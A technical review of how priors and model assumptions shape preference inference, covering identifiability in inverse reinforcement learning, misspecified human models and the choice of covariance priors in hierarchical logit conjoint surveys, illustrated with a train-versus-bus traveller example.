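An undetermined direction is a way of changing the utility function, together with α if α is unknown, that leaves the probability of every observed choice unchanged. Along such a direction the prior decides everything, and the proof takes only a few lines. Write the unknowns as φ, which the likelihood depends on, and ψ, which stands for everything else. In the example, ψ could be α. The joint prior is $p(\varphi)\,p(\psi\mid\varphi)$, so by Bayes' theorem

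$$p(\varphi,\psi\mid c)=\frac{P(c\mid\varphi)\,p(\varphi)\,p(\psi\mid\varphi)}{\int P(c\mid\varphi')\,p(\varphi')\,d\varphi'}$$

ψ has disappeared from the denominator because $p(\psi\mid\varphi')$ integrates to one for each value of φ'. Integrating both sides over ψ removes it from the numerator as well and gives the posterior of φ:

$$p(\varphi\mid c)=\frac{P(c\mid\varphi)\,p(\varphi)}{\int P(c\mid\varphi')\,p(\varphi')\,d\varphi'}$$

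Dividing the first equation by the second leaves

$$p(\psi\mid\varphi,c)=p(\psi\mid\varphi)$$

The posterior of ψ given φ is the same as its prior given φ. The argument doesn't depend on the number of choices, so this holds after one trip or a million.

This does not mean that the analyst learns nothing about ψ. As Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, point out, the data can still shift beliefs about ψ overall if the prior links it to φ. Suppose the analysts consider three kinds of traveller and then watch a very large number of trips, 73 percent of them by train:

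| Kind of traveller | Chance of taking the train | First analyst, before and after | Second analyst, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2, 30 euros an hour | 0.73 | 0.2 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.75 |
| α = 0.1, 40 euros an hour | 0.73 | 0.2 → 0.5 | 0.1 → 0.25 |
| α = 0.2, 10 euros an hour | 0.27 | 0.6 → 0 | 0.6 → 0 |

The trips have ruled out the 10-euro traveller, so each analyst now gives the 40-euro traveller two and a half times the probability they started with. But the odds between 30 and 40 euros are still one to one for the first analyst and three to one for the second, as they were before the first trip. An analyst who fixes α at 0.2 from the start gives the 40-euro traveller no prior probability and reports 30 euros, while one who fixes it at 0.1 reports 40 euros from the same trips.

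Florens and Simoni recall Lindley's 1971 remark that undetermined parameters cause no real difficulty for a Bayesian, since a proper prior always yields a posterior. That is true of the calculation, but the posterior doesn't show which part of it came from the prior. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) quotes the economist Dale Poirier's warning that "there is no Bayesian free lunch". It also explains that when the likelihood leaves a parameter undetermined, a posterior exists only if the prior of that parameter, given the determined ones, integrates to one. Ramachandran and Amir's improper prior fails this condition for one undetermined quantity, a constant added to every reward.

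With enough choices, a different menu can separate the two travellers. If the train saves 60 minutes for the same extra 10 euros, the 30-euro traveller takes it with probability 0.98 and the 40-euro traveller with probability 0.95. If the 30-euro traveller is the real one, an analyst who starts with even odds needs about 185 choices on average to reach odds of ten to one. If the train instead saves the original half hour and costs 20 euros more, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.50, and about 21 choices are enough.

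Without such a menu, an analyst can still report which part of the answer is open. On the original menu, a traveller who takes the train 73 percent of the time must value an hour at more than 20 euros. If α lies between 0.05 and 1, the value is between 22 and 60 euros. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) shows more generally that, with enough data, the posterior settles on the region that the data allow and keeps the prior's shape inside it. Some econometricians would rather not depend on that shape. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes an approach due to Giacomini and Kitagawa, in which the analyst chooses one prior for the determined parameters and combines it with every possible conditional prior for the rest. The answer is then a range, here 22 to 60 euros. This range doesn't overstate what the choices show, but it is wide and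 ignores anything the analyst does know about how reliably travellers choose.

### Reward functions that lead to the same behaviour

Sequential problems have many more undetermined directions, because people reveal only the sum of present and future rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue changes to a reward function that no amount of a given kind of data can reveal. The best known is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and changes the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ to

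$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The additions cancel along any path because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. Every Q* value in state $s$ therefore falls by $\Phi(s)$, whichever action the agent takes. The softmax rule depends only on differences between the actions' Q* values, so the behaviour stays the same.

In the railcard example, let Φ be 50 when the traveller has a card and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.9, buying the card then brings an extra 45 euros' worth of pleasure, and each later day with the card brings 5 euros' worth of annoyance. Discounted back to the day of purchase, the annoyance totals 45 euros and cancels the pleasure. A traveller who cares only about time and money therefore makes the same choices as one who also loves buying the card and hates carrying it. The difference could matter to a railway that wants to know whether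 customers find the card a nuisance, but not to an assistant deciding whether to buy one for the traveller, since potential shaping never changes which policy is best.

Skalse and colleagues turn this observation into a general test. An ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result. The difference between the two travellers with a 0.73 chance of taking the train is harmless for forecasting ticket sales on the original menu, but it matters for deciding whether to build a faster line, because one traveller values the time saved a third more than the other does.

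Other ambiguities are harmless until the world changes. Skalse and colleagues note that rewards for transitions that cannot happen can take any value, because they have no effect on behaviour. If no night train runs, a traveller's trips give no evidence of how much they would like one. Once the railway introduces one, an assistant that books the traveller's tickets will act on whatever the prior assumed.

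States that a person could have entered but never did are a less extreme case. Avoiding a state is evidence that it isn't very good, but weak evidence of how bad it is. Suppose the traveller could also take a ferry, and the analyst, with α at 0.2, wonders whether its utility is 30 or 300 euros below that of the usual choice. The difference would matter if the ferry were ever the only way home. The traveller would take the ferry about once in 400 trips in the first case and practically never in the second, so 100 trips without it shift the odds by a factor of only 1.3 towards the larger gap.

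Watching the person in several environments reduces the ambiguity for the same reason that a second menu does, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that removing all of it will never be realistic outside very narrow domains.

### Determined in principle, uncertain in practice

A parameter can be hard to learn from a realistic number of choices even when enough choices would determine it. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) measured this difficulty with simulated people who chose among uncertain prospects. The analyst had to infer α from the choices, along with the utilities of the outcomes and the weights that turn a prospect's features into beliefs about its outcome. There were three possible outcomes, and the worst had a fixed utility of 0 and the best a fixed utility of 1, so only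 the middle outcome's utility was unknown.

Helzner's program recovered α well. Its 90 percent intervals contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulations, which is the expected rate, and doubling the number of uncertain choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in α by 27 percent. The estimates of beliefs and utilities hardly moved from their priors. Beliefs and utilities affect choices only through expected utility, which multiplies them together, so a person who turns down a bet may think it unlikely to pay or may care little about the prize. Gambles with stated probabilities should separate the two, because the person's own beliefs play no part in them, and Helzner proved that a varied enough set of such gambles determines the utilities. In the simulations, however, replacing 25 of 50 uncertain choices with these gambles narrowed the intervals for the utilities by only 0.8 percent.

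The result for α is specific to this set-up. Helzner fixed the scale of utility, drew the true values from the same prior that the program used, and found that the estimates for the most reliable choosers were pulled towards the middle of that prior. Helzner did not design the gambles to be as informative as possible, but inferring a single unknown utility is about as easy as such problems get.

Simulation-based calibration, a standard check, can miss this problem. It draws true parameter values from the prior, simulates data from them and tests whether the posterior intervals contain those values as often as they should. All three sets of parameters in the simulations passed. A program that ignored the data and returned the prior would also pass, so the test can detect faulty software but not uninformative choices.

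Helzner applied the model to choices made by two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These choices could not determine the beliefs, because there were 64 free belief weights in one task and 96 in the other, but the 30 items on offer gave at most 29 independent differences in expected utility. More choices among the same items would not have solved this.

### Goals and irrationality

In all these cases the analyst knew how wants turn into choices, apart from the value of α. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. They also suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation,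 so further observation cannot help.

If the planner is unrestricted, every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from it. Under the softmax rule, for example, suppose we reverse all of the traveller's utilities, so that they want to waste both time and money, and change α from 0.2 to −0.2. The product of α and utility stays the same on every menu, so varying the prices and times cannot distinguish the two accounts. Analysts rule out the reversed utilities by requiring α to be positive, but the traveller's choices provide no evidence for that requirement.

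Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations makes the problem worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Some very simple pairs fit the behaviour perfectly but are useless. In one, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner always produces the observed behaviour. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the largest immediate reward. A program for any pair that fits can also generate the behaviour, by running the planner on the reward function, and a few more instructions turn that behaviour into one of the useless pairs. The shortest program for a useless pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits.

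A realistic description of the person is probably much longer than the useless pairs, because it has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and a full account would have to explain why the shift was larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that a realistic description contains information that is not in the behaviour. They argue for the greater length of the realistic description only as a conjecture, but they prove that the useless pairs are simple in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

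"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that reversing both the reward function and the planner gives a pair of similar length, and concludes that simplicity cannot separate a person's goals from their opposite. This conclusion is less convincing than the paper's argument about useless pairs, which fit the person's behaviour but reveal nothing about their goals. If reversing both takes ten extra bits and the prior halves with every bit, the original pair is about a thousand times more probable than its reverse. However, the size of that advantage depends on the programming language, and it does not help rule out the useless pairs.

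Armstrong and Mindermann write that this conclusion is "no reason for despair", and hope that a few modest assumptions about people, together with enough data, will resolve the remaining ambiguity. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Requiring α to be positive is one such assumption, and it rules out the traveller who wants to waste time and money. A more flexible version starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to include systematic mistakes if the data support them. An analyst might also assume that people make fewer mistakes when they have time to think, or that what they say about their goals is usually roughly true.

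In Bayesian terms, these assumptions are a prior over planners, the ways a person might act on a reward function. The likelihood of a reward function is an average over planners, so the analyst cannot calculate it without deciding how probable each planner is. How much the analyst must assume is an open question. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and found it difficult without prior knowledge.

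### Errors in the model of how people choose

Any such assumptions will be partly wrong. More data do not correct the error, and can make the analyst more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a traveller values an hour at 30 euros but is short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.5. After discounting, the time the railcard saves is worth only 30 euros, half the card's price, so the traveller almost never buys it. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 expects a 30-euro traveller to buy the card on any given day with probability 0.69, and a 10-euro traveller with probability 0.12. If the analyst starts by treating the two values as equally likely, five days without a purchase raise the probability of 10 euros to 0.995.

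Bochkina explains that when the model is wrong, the posterior typically concentrates on the parameter value whose predictions come closest to the real behaviour, which may be far from the value the analyst wants. The posterior's width is also wrong, so it no longer measures how far off the estimate is likely to be.

Hong and colleagues asked how large these errors can get. They studied the single best-fitting reward function, without a prior, and assumed that perfect knowledge of the person would determine the reward uniquely. Their first theorem shows that, for any assumed model and any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model while the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

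Their example shows how contrived such a person has to be. The person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the analyst sees a single pick. The person follows the softmax rule except when the reward parameter is below 0.001. In that case, numbers in a tiny interval around the observed pick are a billion times more likely than the rule predicts. The interval can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes. But the observed pick falls inside it, so someone who knew about the exception would infer a parameter below 0.001, while an analyst using the plain softmax rule would not. There is no reason to expect real biases to single out the actions that end up in the data.

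The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards at some minimum rate *c* or faster. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone stop choosing vanilla, raising it further must never make them switch back. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most 2/*c* times the average divergence between the assumed behaviour and the real behaviour. Improving the model of the person enough to halve this divergence therefore halves the bound.

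Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the assumed model of a player affect the inferred reward, using small grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft. Some simulated players underestimated how often their moves would go astray, some were short-sighted, and some were still learning the game. The researchers also recorded ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash, and trained a program to imitate the group. They then moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. In every test, the error in the inferred reward shrank without sudden jumps as the assumed model got closer to the player's behaviour.

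This is encouraging, but the problems were easy because each had only one unknown number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad. With many unknowns, strong concavity is a demanding assumption. It requires every action's probability to respond to every change in the reward function, which rules out undetermined directions from the start. The bounds can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose a player has five possible moves, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.8, but the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9. The bound on the divergence is then 50, far more than one would expect from such a small difference.

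Errors are much larger when the model assumes the wrong kind of irrationality. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared inference using the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with inference that always assumed the softmax rule. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than any of the irrationalities did when the analyst knew about them. In one example, a person who could see only a few steps ahead walked to a nearby reward and missed a better one further away. Under the softmax model, this was evidence that the nearby reward was almost as good. This is compatible with the theorem of Hong and colleagues, because a short-sighted person can behave very differently from the softmax rule, and the theorem's bound grows with that difference.

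An analyst can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Freedman, Shah and Dragan with studying this problem and describes the standard models of behaviour as wrong in most applications. Suppose the train is sold out on a third of days and the analyst does not know it. The 30-euro traveller then takes the train on 49 percent of days instead of 73 percent. With α fixed at 0.2, the analyst will conclude from any large number of trips that the traveller values an hour at 19.5 euros.

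### When the truth has no prior probability

Wrong assumptions about utilities can do the same kind of damage. A prior probability of zero can never rise, so the statistician Dennis Lindley advised against assigning it to anything logically possible. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) explains that Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

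Breaking the rule by excluding the true value from the prior can produce a posterior that looks better than a correct one. Brunel shows that such a posterior concentrates on the permitted value whose predictions are closest to the truth. Suppose an analyst with α fixed at 0.2 gives the value of an hour a uniform prior between 5 and 25 euros, and the traveller's true value is 30. After 1,000 choices on the original menu, the posterior lies on average only about 9 cents below the 25-euro limit. A prior that allowed 30 euros would have given a posterior centred near the right value with a standard deviation of about 70 cents, so the wrong answer appears several times more precise.

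When a posterior is concentrated at a limit of the prior, the analyst can see the problem and widen the prior. Exclusions that come from the form of the utility function are harder to notice. For example, a prior over weighted sums of speed and distance gives no probability to the preferences of Levine and colleagues' driver, who slowed down only near police, however widely the weights range.

A prior over utility functions gives no probability to the possibility that a person has no utility function. Every model in this field makes this exclusion, and it is the most far-reaching one. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that the assumption is itself a moral commitment presented as a modelling choice. The argument rests on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin was right, no single scale can rank all outcomes, and more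 data will not uncover one. Philosophers still dispute his view, and it is more plausible for conflicts between liberty and equality than for choices between train tickets. For a narrow enough set of choices, a single scale may be a good approximation even if Berlin was right about values in general.

One alternative is to keep several scales and leave some options unranked. Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the problem, since someone who has to act must still pick an option by weighting the scales, choosing arbitrarily or asking the person. This is a fair objection to treating such a model as a complete guide to action, but not a reason to exclude unranked options from the prior. Including them would at least let the analyst see which comparisons the person has not settled.

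Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone who has to choose between options they cannot compare will look irrational to an analyst, because they may choose differently each time. They note that such forced choices are routine when companies collect comparisons for training language models, since the people comparing two answers usually have to pick one.

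A few observations may not reveal the mistake. Suppose a traveller wavers between valuing an hour at 15 euros and valuing it at 40. When both values make the same option better, the traveller chooses it 98 percent of the time. When they don't, as on the original menu, the traveller takes the train half the time. If the train instead saves an hour for 10 euros, it is worth taking at either value, so the traveller takes it 98 percent of the time. An ordinary softmax model with an hour worth 20 euros and α at 0.4 fits both results perfectly.

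The two accounts make different predictions if the half-hour saving costs 12 euros instead of 10. The softmax model now predicts that the traveller will take the train 31 percent of the time, but the real share remains at 50 percent because the traveller's two valuations still disagree. If the prior contains only single utility functions, the analyst's program will adjust its estimate of the value of an hour, lower α, and infer that the traveller chooses less reliably.

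## How much the prior changes estimates from choice surveys

Researchers have measured the effect of the prior most thoroughly in choice surveys, which are common in marketing, transport planning and health economics. In a typical survey, a few hundred people each answer ten to twenty questions, such as which of several cameras they would buy. So few answers are seldom enough to estimate each person's utilities separately, so analysts estimate everyone's together. To do this they need a prior on how much people differ, and it affects the estimates more than the other priors do.

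### The hierarchical logit model

A hierarchical model treats each person's utilities as a draw from a population distribution, and the analyst estimates the distribution and the individual utilities together. In *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Choice Models*, Goeken, Kurz and Steiner call the logit version the state of the art for choice surveys. Person $n$ has a list of weights $w_n$, and an option's utility is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Choices follow the softmax rule with α fixed at 1, so someone who answers carelessly appears in the model as a person with small weights.

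The weights follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. μ contains the average weights. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each weight across people, and the other entries show which weights go together, for example whether people who dislike high prices also care less about brand. With six weights, Σ has 21 separate numbers. The posterior covers the population and every individual at once:

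$$P(\mu,\Sigma,w_1,\dots,w_N\mid c)\propto P(\mu)\,P(\Sigma)\prod_{n=1}^{N}P(c_n\mid w_n)\,\mathcal N(w_n\mid\mu,\Sigma)$$

where $c_n$ stands for the choices of person $n$. No formula gives this posterior directly, so programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a long random walk that visits values in proportion to their posterior probability. The usual sampler repeats three steps:

1. Draw μ from a normal distribution centred on the average of everyone's current weights, with covariance Σ/N.
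2. Draw Σ, given how far everyone's current weights lie from μ.
3. For each person, propose a small random change to the weights. Multiply the likelihood of the person's choices by the density of the weights in the current population. Accept the change if this product rises, and otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one.

After thousands of rounds, the program discards the early ones and averages the rest. Step 3 pulls each person's estimated utilities towards the population average, more strongly when Σ is small. An analyst who overestimates how much people differ will therefore give each person's few answers too much weight.

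### The inverse Wishart prior

Most software uses an inverse Wishart prior for Σ. It has two settings, the degrees of freedom ν and a scale matrix $T$, and its density is

$$P(\Sigma)\propto|\Sigma|^{-(\nu+p+1)/2}\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(T\Sigma^{-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the number of weights. It became the default because it makes step 2 easy. Given everyone's weights, the distribution of Σ is again inverse Wishart, with $N$ added to ν and the sum of $(w_n-\mu)(w_n-\mu)^{\top}$ added to $T$. The program can draw from it in one go.

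That convenience has two side effects. One is that the prior gives almost no probability to variances near zero. Each variance is distributed as the matching diagonal entry of $T$ divided by a chi-squared variable with $\nu-p+1$ degrees of freedom, so a tiny variance requires an enormous chi-squared draw. Akinc and Vandebroek (2018), in *Bayesian estimation of mixed logit models*, compared several families of priors for Σ and concluded that the defaults in many packages can give very unreliable results. Their tests included six inverse Wishart priors from the choice literature. For a survey with six weights, these priors imply the following, with $I$ standing for the identity matrix:

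| ν | $T$ | Median variance | Chance of a variance below 0.25 | Correlations between weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $I$ | 2.2 | 5% | Mostly near −1 or 1 |
| 6 | $6I$ | 13 | Under one in a million | Mostly near −1 or 1 |
| 7 | $7I$ | 5.0 | Under one in a million | All equally likely |
| 9 | $9I$ | 2.7 | Under one in a million | Somewhat more likely near 0 |
| 10 | $10I$ | 2.3 | Under one in a million | Somewhat more likely near 0 |
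| 21 | $2.1I$ | 0.14 | 94% | Close to 0 |

The fourth row is the default in bayesm, an R package for marketing data. Its average variance is $(p+3)/2$, or 4.5 with six weights and 6.5 with ten, so adding attributes to a survey raises the prior average for how much people differ on each one. bayesm's *Constrained MNL Vignette* describes this default as centred on the identity matrix, which suggests a variance of 1, but the identity matrix is the average of $\Sigma^{-1}$, not of $\Sigma$.

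The inverse Wishart prior's other side effect is to link large variances to extreme correlations. With two weights, ν at 3 and $T$ equal to the identity matrix, every correlation is equally likely when averaged over all variances. But the chance that the correlation is above 0.8 or below −0.8 is 81 percent if both variances are 4, and less than 0.1 percent if both are 0.25. An analyst who learns that people's weights vary widely would therefore also expect the two weights to be strongly correlated, before seeing any evidence about the correlation.

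Statisticians have proposed several alternatives. The separation strategy removes the link completely by giving standard deviations and correlations independent priors, but it does not work with the standard sampler, so it needs other software and longer computation. The scaled inverse Wishart prior weakens the link by multiplying an inverse Wishart matrix by separate scale factors, but it has more settings to choose. Huang and Wand's half-t prior makes the diagonal of $T$ random as well. It allows small standard deviations, has few settings and adds only one easy step to the sampler.

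These alternatives have drawbacks too. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) examined the simpler problem of a single standard deviation and found less bias in most settings under half-t priors than under inverse gamma priors, the one-dimensional relatives of the inverse Wishart. But the half-t priors also gave wider intervals, and more convergence problems when the true standard deviation was very small.

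### Fifteen priors on simulated surveys

Nobody knows the true utilities behind a real survey, so Akinc and Vandebroek simulated people whose weights they had chosen. Each simulated survey had 200 respondents, who answered 18 questions with three options each. The options differed in three attributes with three levels, which makes six weights. Four scenarios crossed the accuracy of people's answers with how much people differed:

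| | Low variation between people | High variation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy (average weights of −0.5 and 0) | Variance 0.25 | Variance 1 |
| High accuracy (average weights of −2 and 0) | Variance 1 | Variance 4 |

The weights were uncorrelated in these scenarios. In three more scenarios, every variance was 1 and six of the fifteen pairs of weights had a correlation of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Akinc and Vandebroek simulated the choices ten times per scenario and fitted the model under 15 priors for Σ: the six in the table above, four versions of the separation strategy, two scaled inverse Wishart priors and three half-t priors. Every fit used the same prior on the average weights, a normal distribution with a variance of 100.

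The estimates of Σ depended heavily on the prior. Four of the inverse Wishart priors, including bayesm's default, practically exclude variances below 0.25. They did poorly when the true variances were small but well when people differed a lot. The prior with ν at 21 was among the best when accuracy and variation were both low, but it did poorly when the true values fell outside its narrow range. The alternatives did fairly well in most scenarios, and the scaled inverse Wishart and half-t priors were very reliable in the scenario with low accuracy and low variation.

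When correlations were strong, a scaled inverse Wishart prior and the inverse Wishart prior with $\nu = 6$ and $T = I$ performed best. The prior with $\nu = 21$ did badly, as did a version of the separation strategy that concentrates correlations near zero. A prior that suits one survey can therefore suit another poorly, and researchers usually don't know in advance how strong the correlations will be.

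The average weights showed a similar pattern across priors, but depended less on the prior. The errors in individuals' weights did not seem to depend on it at all, so a researcher who wants to know what each respondent prefers could apparently have used any of the 15 priors.

Akinc and Vandebroek also compared the Bayesian estimates with those from maximum simulated likelihood, the main alternative, which finds the μ and Σ that make everyone's choices most probable and puts no prior on either. The method approximates that probability by averaging over random draws of the weights. The packages they list use 40 to 100 draws by default, which was clearly too few when people differed a lot, because the draws then have a larger space to cover. Even with 1,000 draws, maximum simulated likelihood was less precise than Bayesian estimation in almost every case, including those where the Bayesian prior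 was badly chosen.

Part of the reason may be that 200 people is a small sample for estimating 21 numbers, so even a poor prior keeps the estimates from fitting noise. The simulations also favored both methods, because the respondents behaved exactly as the model assumes. Akinc and Vandebroek show the errors in box plots of ten repetitions, which is enough to see the large differences between priors but too few to rank the good ones.

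### Why spread, averages and individuals respond differently

The prior affects the three levels differently because the answers give more evidence about some than others. For example, suppose a simplified model has one weight, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 across 200 people, and each person's answers measure it with an error variance of 0.5. The analyst uses bayesm's default prior for six weights, whose diagonal entry in $T$ is 9.

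If the analyst could see all 200 people's weights exactly, the squared distances from the mean would add up to about 50. The prior adds 9 to this sum, which makes the estimated variance 0.29. But the analyst sees only noisy measurements, whose scatter could come from real differences or from error. The prior leads the analyst to attribute more of the scatter to real differences, which raises the estimate to about 0.43. With 1,000 people, the estimate would be 0.30. If the true variance were 4, the sum for 200 people would be 800, and adding 9 would hardly matter.

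As in Chajewska and Koller's model, each individual's estimate lies between the person's own measurement and the average. The best estimate keeps 0.33 of the gap between the average and the measurement, which is the true variance divided by the sum of that variance and 0.5. An analyst who believes the variance is 0.43 keeps 0.46. This adds more measurement noise but reduces the error from pulling unusual people towards the average, and the two effects nearly cancel. The typical error in a person's weight rises by only 4 percent, although the assumed variance is about 70 percent too high.

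The average weight moves slightly because its estimate in a logit model depends on the spread. For a given average weight, more spread brings the group's choices closer to an even split, so a model with too much spread needs a larger average weight to fit the same choices. In the example, 62 percent of choices go to an option with one more unit of the attribute. With a variance of 0.43, the model fits this with an average weight of 0.52 instead of 0.50.

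Alvarez, Niemi and Simpson (2014), in *Bayesian Inference for a Covariance Matrix*, found the same upward bias in variances outside choice surveys when the true variance was small relative to the prior mean, and it persisted in large samples. They also found correlations biased towards zero, as one would expect when a prior with a diagonal $T$ adds to the variances but not to the covariances. The other priors they tried generally worked well.

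### Later simulations and commercial data

*On the effect of HB covariance matrix prior settings* (Hein, Kurz and Steiner, 2019) tested different prior variances and prior degrees of freedom in a simulation with six experimental factors. Raising the prior variance caused overfitting and made the estimates of the true parameters much less accurate, but hardly affected how well the model predicted new choices. Changing the degrees of freedom made no noticeable difference.

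The harm from a large prior variance agrees with Akinc and Vandebroek's results for Σ. Hein and colleagues also found effects on the individual level of the model, where Akinc and Vandebroek saw none, possibly because Hein and colleagues tried more extreme settings. In the example with one weight, ignoring the population altogether would increase the typical individual error by 73 percent.

The finding about degrees of freedom probably depends on the size of the survey. Sawtooth Software's *HB Advanced Settings (Applies to Both CBC and ACBC)*, a manual for the company's choice-survey software, explains that their effect depends on how large they are relative to the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents, 5 and 50 degrees of freedom give about the same result, but with 100 respondents, a setting of 50 has a big impact.

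Sawtooth has also tested its settings on about 50 data sets from real commercial surveys, in *What Are the Optimal HB Priors Settings for CBC and MaxDiff Studies?* (Orme and Williams, 2016). For each data set, Orme and Williams held out one or two questions per person, fitted the model under 25 combinations of prior variance and degrees of freedom, and counted how often people chose the option with the highest predicted utility. They repeated this on resampled data until they had about 30,000 predictions per data set.

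Sawtooth's default settings were optimal for none of the data sets, which is unsurprising because a preset value rarely falls exactly at the peak of a smooth curve. Most gains from better settings were small, and some were negligible. Among surveys with few attributes, the largest gain was 6.25 percent of the original hit rate. In an earlier test that Orme and Williams describe, on a survey with very little information per person, reducing the prior variance from 2 to 0.25 and raising the degrees of freedom from 5 to 30 increased the hit rate from 61.8 to 65.1 percent. In a 2001 study, a single set of utilities for everyone predicted individuals' choices better than utilities estimated with the defaults on four of nine data sets.

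The best prior variance fell as the number of attributes grew. Orme and Williams recommend 1.5 for two attributes, 0.8 for three or four, 0.5 for five or six, 0.3 for seven to nine and 0.2 for ten or more. They suspect this is because people answer less reliably when they have more to consider. Another reason may be that, with a fixed variance per weight, each added attribute makes the choices implied by the prior more predictable, as in the earlier example with ten attributes. The recommended variance times the number of attributes stays between about 2 and 3, which would keep that predictability roughly constant.

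Sawtooth has a commercial interest in these results, since Orme and Williams were also presenting a tool that searches for better settings. They acknowledge that the tool offers only slight improvements for most data sets, and the company lowered its default prior variance for standard choice surveys from 2 to 1. Hit rates depend only on which option has the highest utility, so a model can have a good hit rate and still be badly wrong about how strongly people feel or how much they differ.

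In *Conjugating Variational Inference for Large Mixed Multinomial Logit Models and Consumer Choice*, Zhang, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2026) call the prior on Σ "particularly impactful". Yet they found almost no difference between a separation prior and Huang and Wand's prior in three sets of simulations. Each simulated group made at least 100 choices, far more than a survey respondent makes, and both priors allow small variances. The result suggests that the choice among flexible priors matters less than moving away from the inverse Wishart default, at least when data are plentiful.

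In *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used people's earlier answers in a real 16-question survey about digital cameras to predict their last four. They compared a fixed broad prior with a population distribution learned from the respondents. The fixed prior predicted best when the model had only a few answers per person, and the learned one predicted best with nine to twelve. This probably reflects how hard it is to learn the population from such short records, since knowing the population should in principle help most when each person has given few answers. The result may also be specific to their method, which approximates each posterior with a neural network.

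### Checking prior sensitivity

An analyst can use four checks to find out how much the prior matters in a particular survey. The checks take some computing time but require no new respondents.

Simulating choices from the prior before fitting a model helps catch priors that imply implausible behavior. bayesm's vignette gives an example in which every price weight is set to $-e^{b}$, to keep it negative, and $b$ is normally distributed. With ten weights and prices in hundreds of dollars, the package's usual defaults would give only about 10 percent of people a price weight between −0.1 and −10. Everyone else would either barely notice an extra 100 dollars or almost never pay an extra 50. For models with this kind of constraint, the package now uses different defaults that put 59 percent of people in that range.

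The next step is to fit the real data under several priors. A reasonable set is the software's default, a half-t prior, and an inverse Wishart prior with a much smaller scale. *A Comparison of Inverse-Wishart Prior Specifications for Covariance Matrices* recommends adding a prior based on a preliminary estimate from the same data. That prior performed best in the paper's simulations of small variances, but it uses the data twice, so it serves better as a comparison than as the only analysis. Two runs of a sampler never agree exactly, so it also helps to fit the model twice under one of the priors, with different random seeds. Differences between priors are meaningful only if they are larger than the difference between those two runs.

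If the fits disagree, the analyst can test which priors recover a known answer. This involves simulating a survey with the same questions and number of respondents from a population with known μ and Σ, then fitting it under each prior. Because the best prior depends on the spread the analyst is trying to estimate, the test is more informative when repeated with variances a quarter as large and four times as large. If the estimates still differ no matter how many simulated respondents the analyst adds, the questions probably leave some combination of parameters undetermined, and only different questions will help.

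*Discrete Choice and Competitive Reactions* (2026) describes an R package called cash that simulates respondents, has them answer a survey and fits the hierarchical model to their choices. Its fitting function does not let users change the prior. The package keeps bayesm's defaults, citing Hein and colleagues, even though they found that the prior variance affects parameter recovery. To compare priors, a user has to fit the simulated choices with another program.

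The last step is to compare the decisions that follow from each fit, which requires the whole population distribution. Pachali, Kurz and Otter (2020), in *How to generalize from a hierarchical model?*, criticise the common practice of using the individual estimates instead, because these do not measure the differences between people consistently. In the example with one weight, 16 percent of people have a negative weight and would rather not have the feature. Because the model pulls each estimate towards the average, only about 4 percent of the individual estimates would be negative, even if the analyst knew the true mean and variance.

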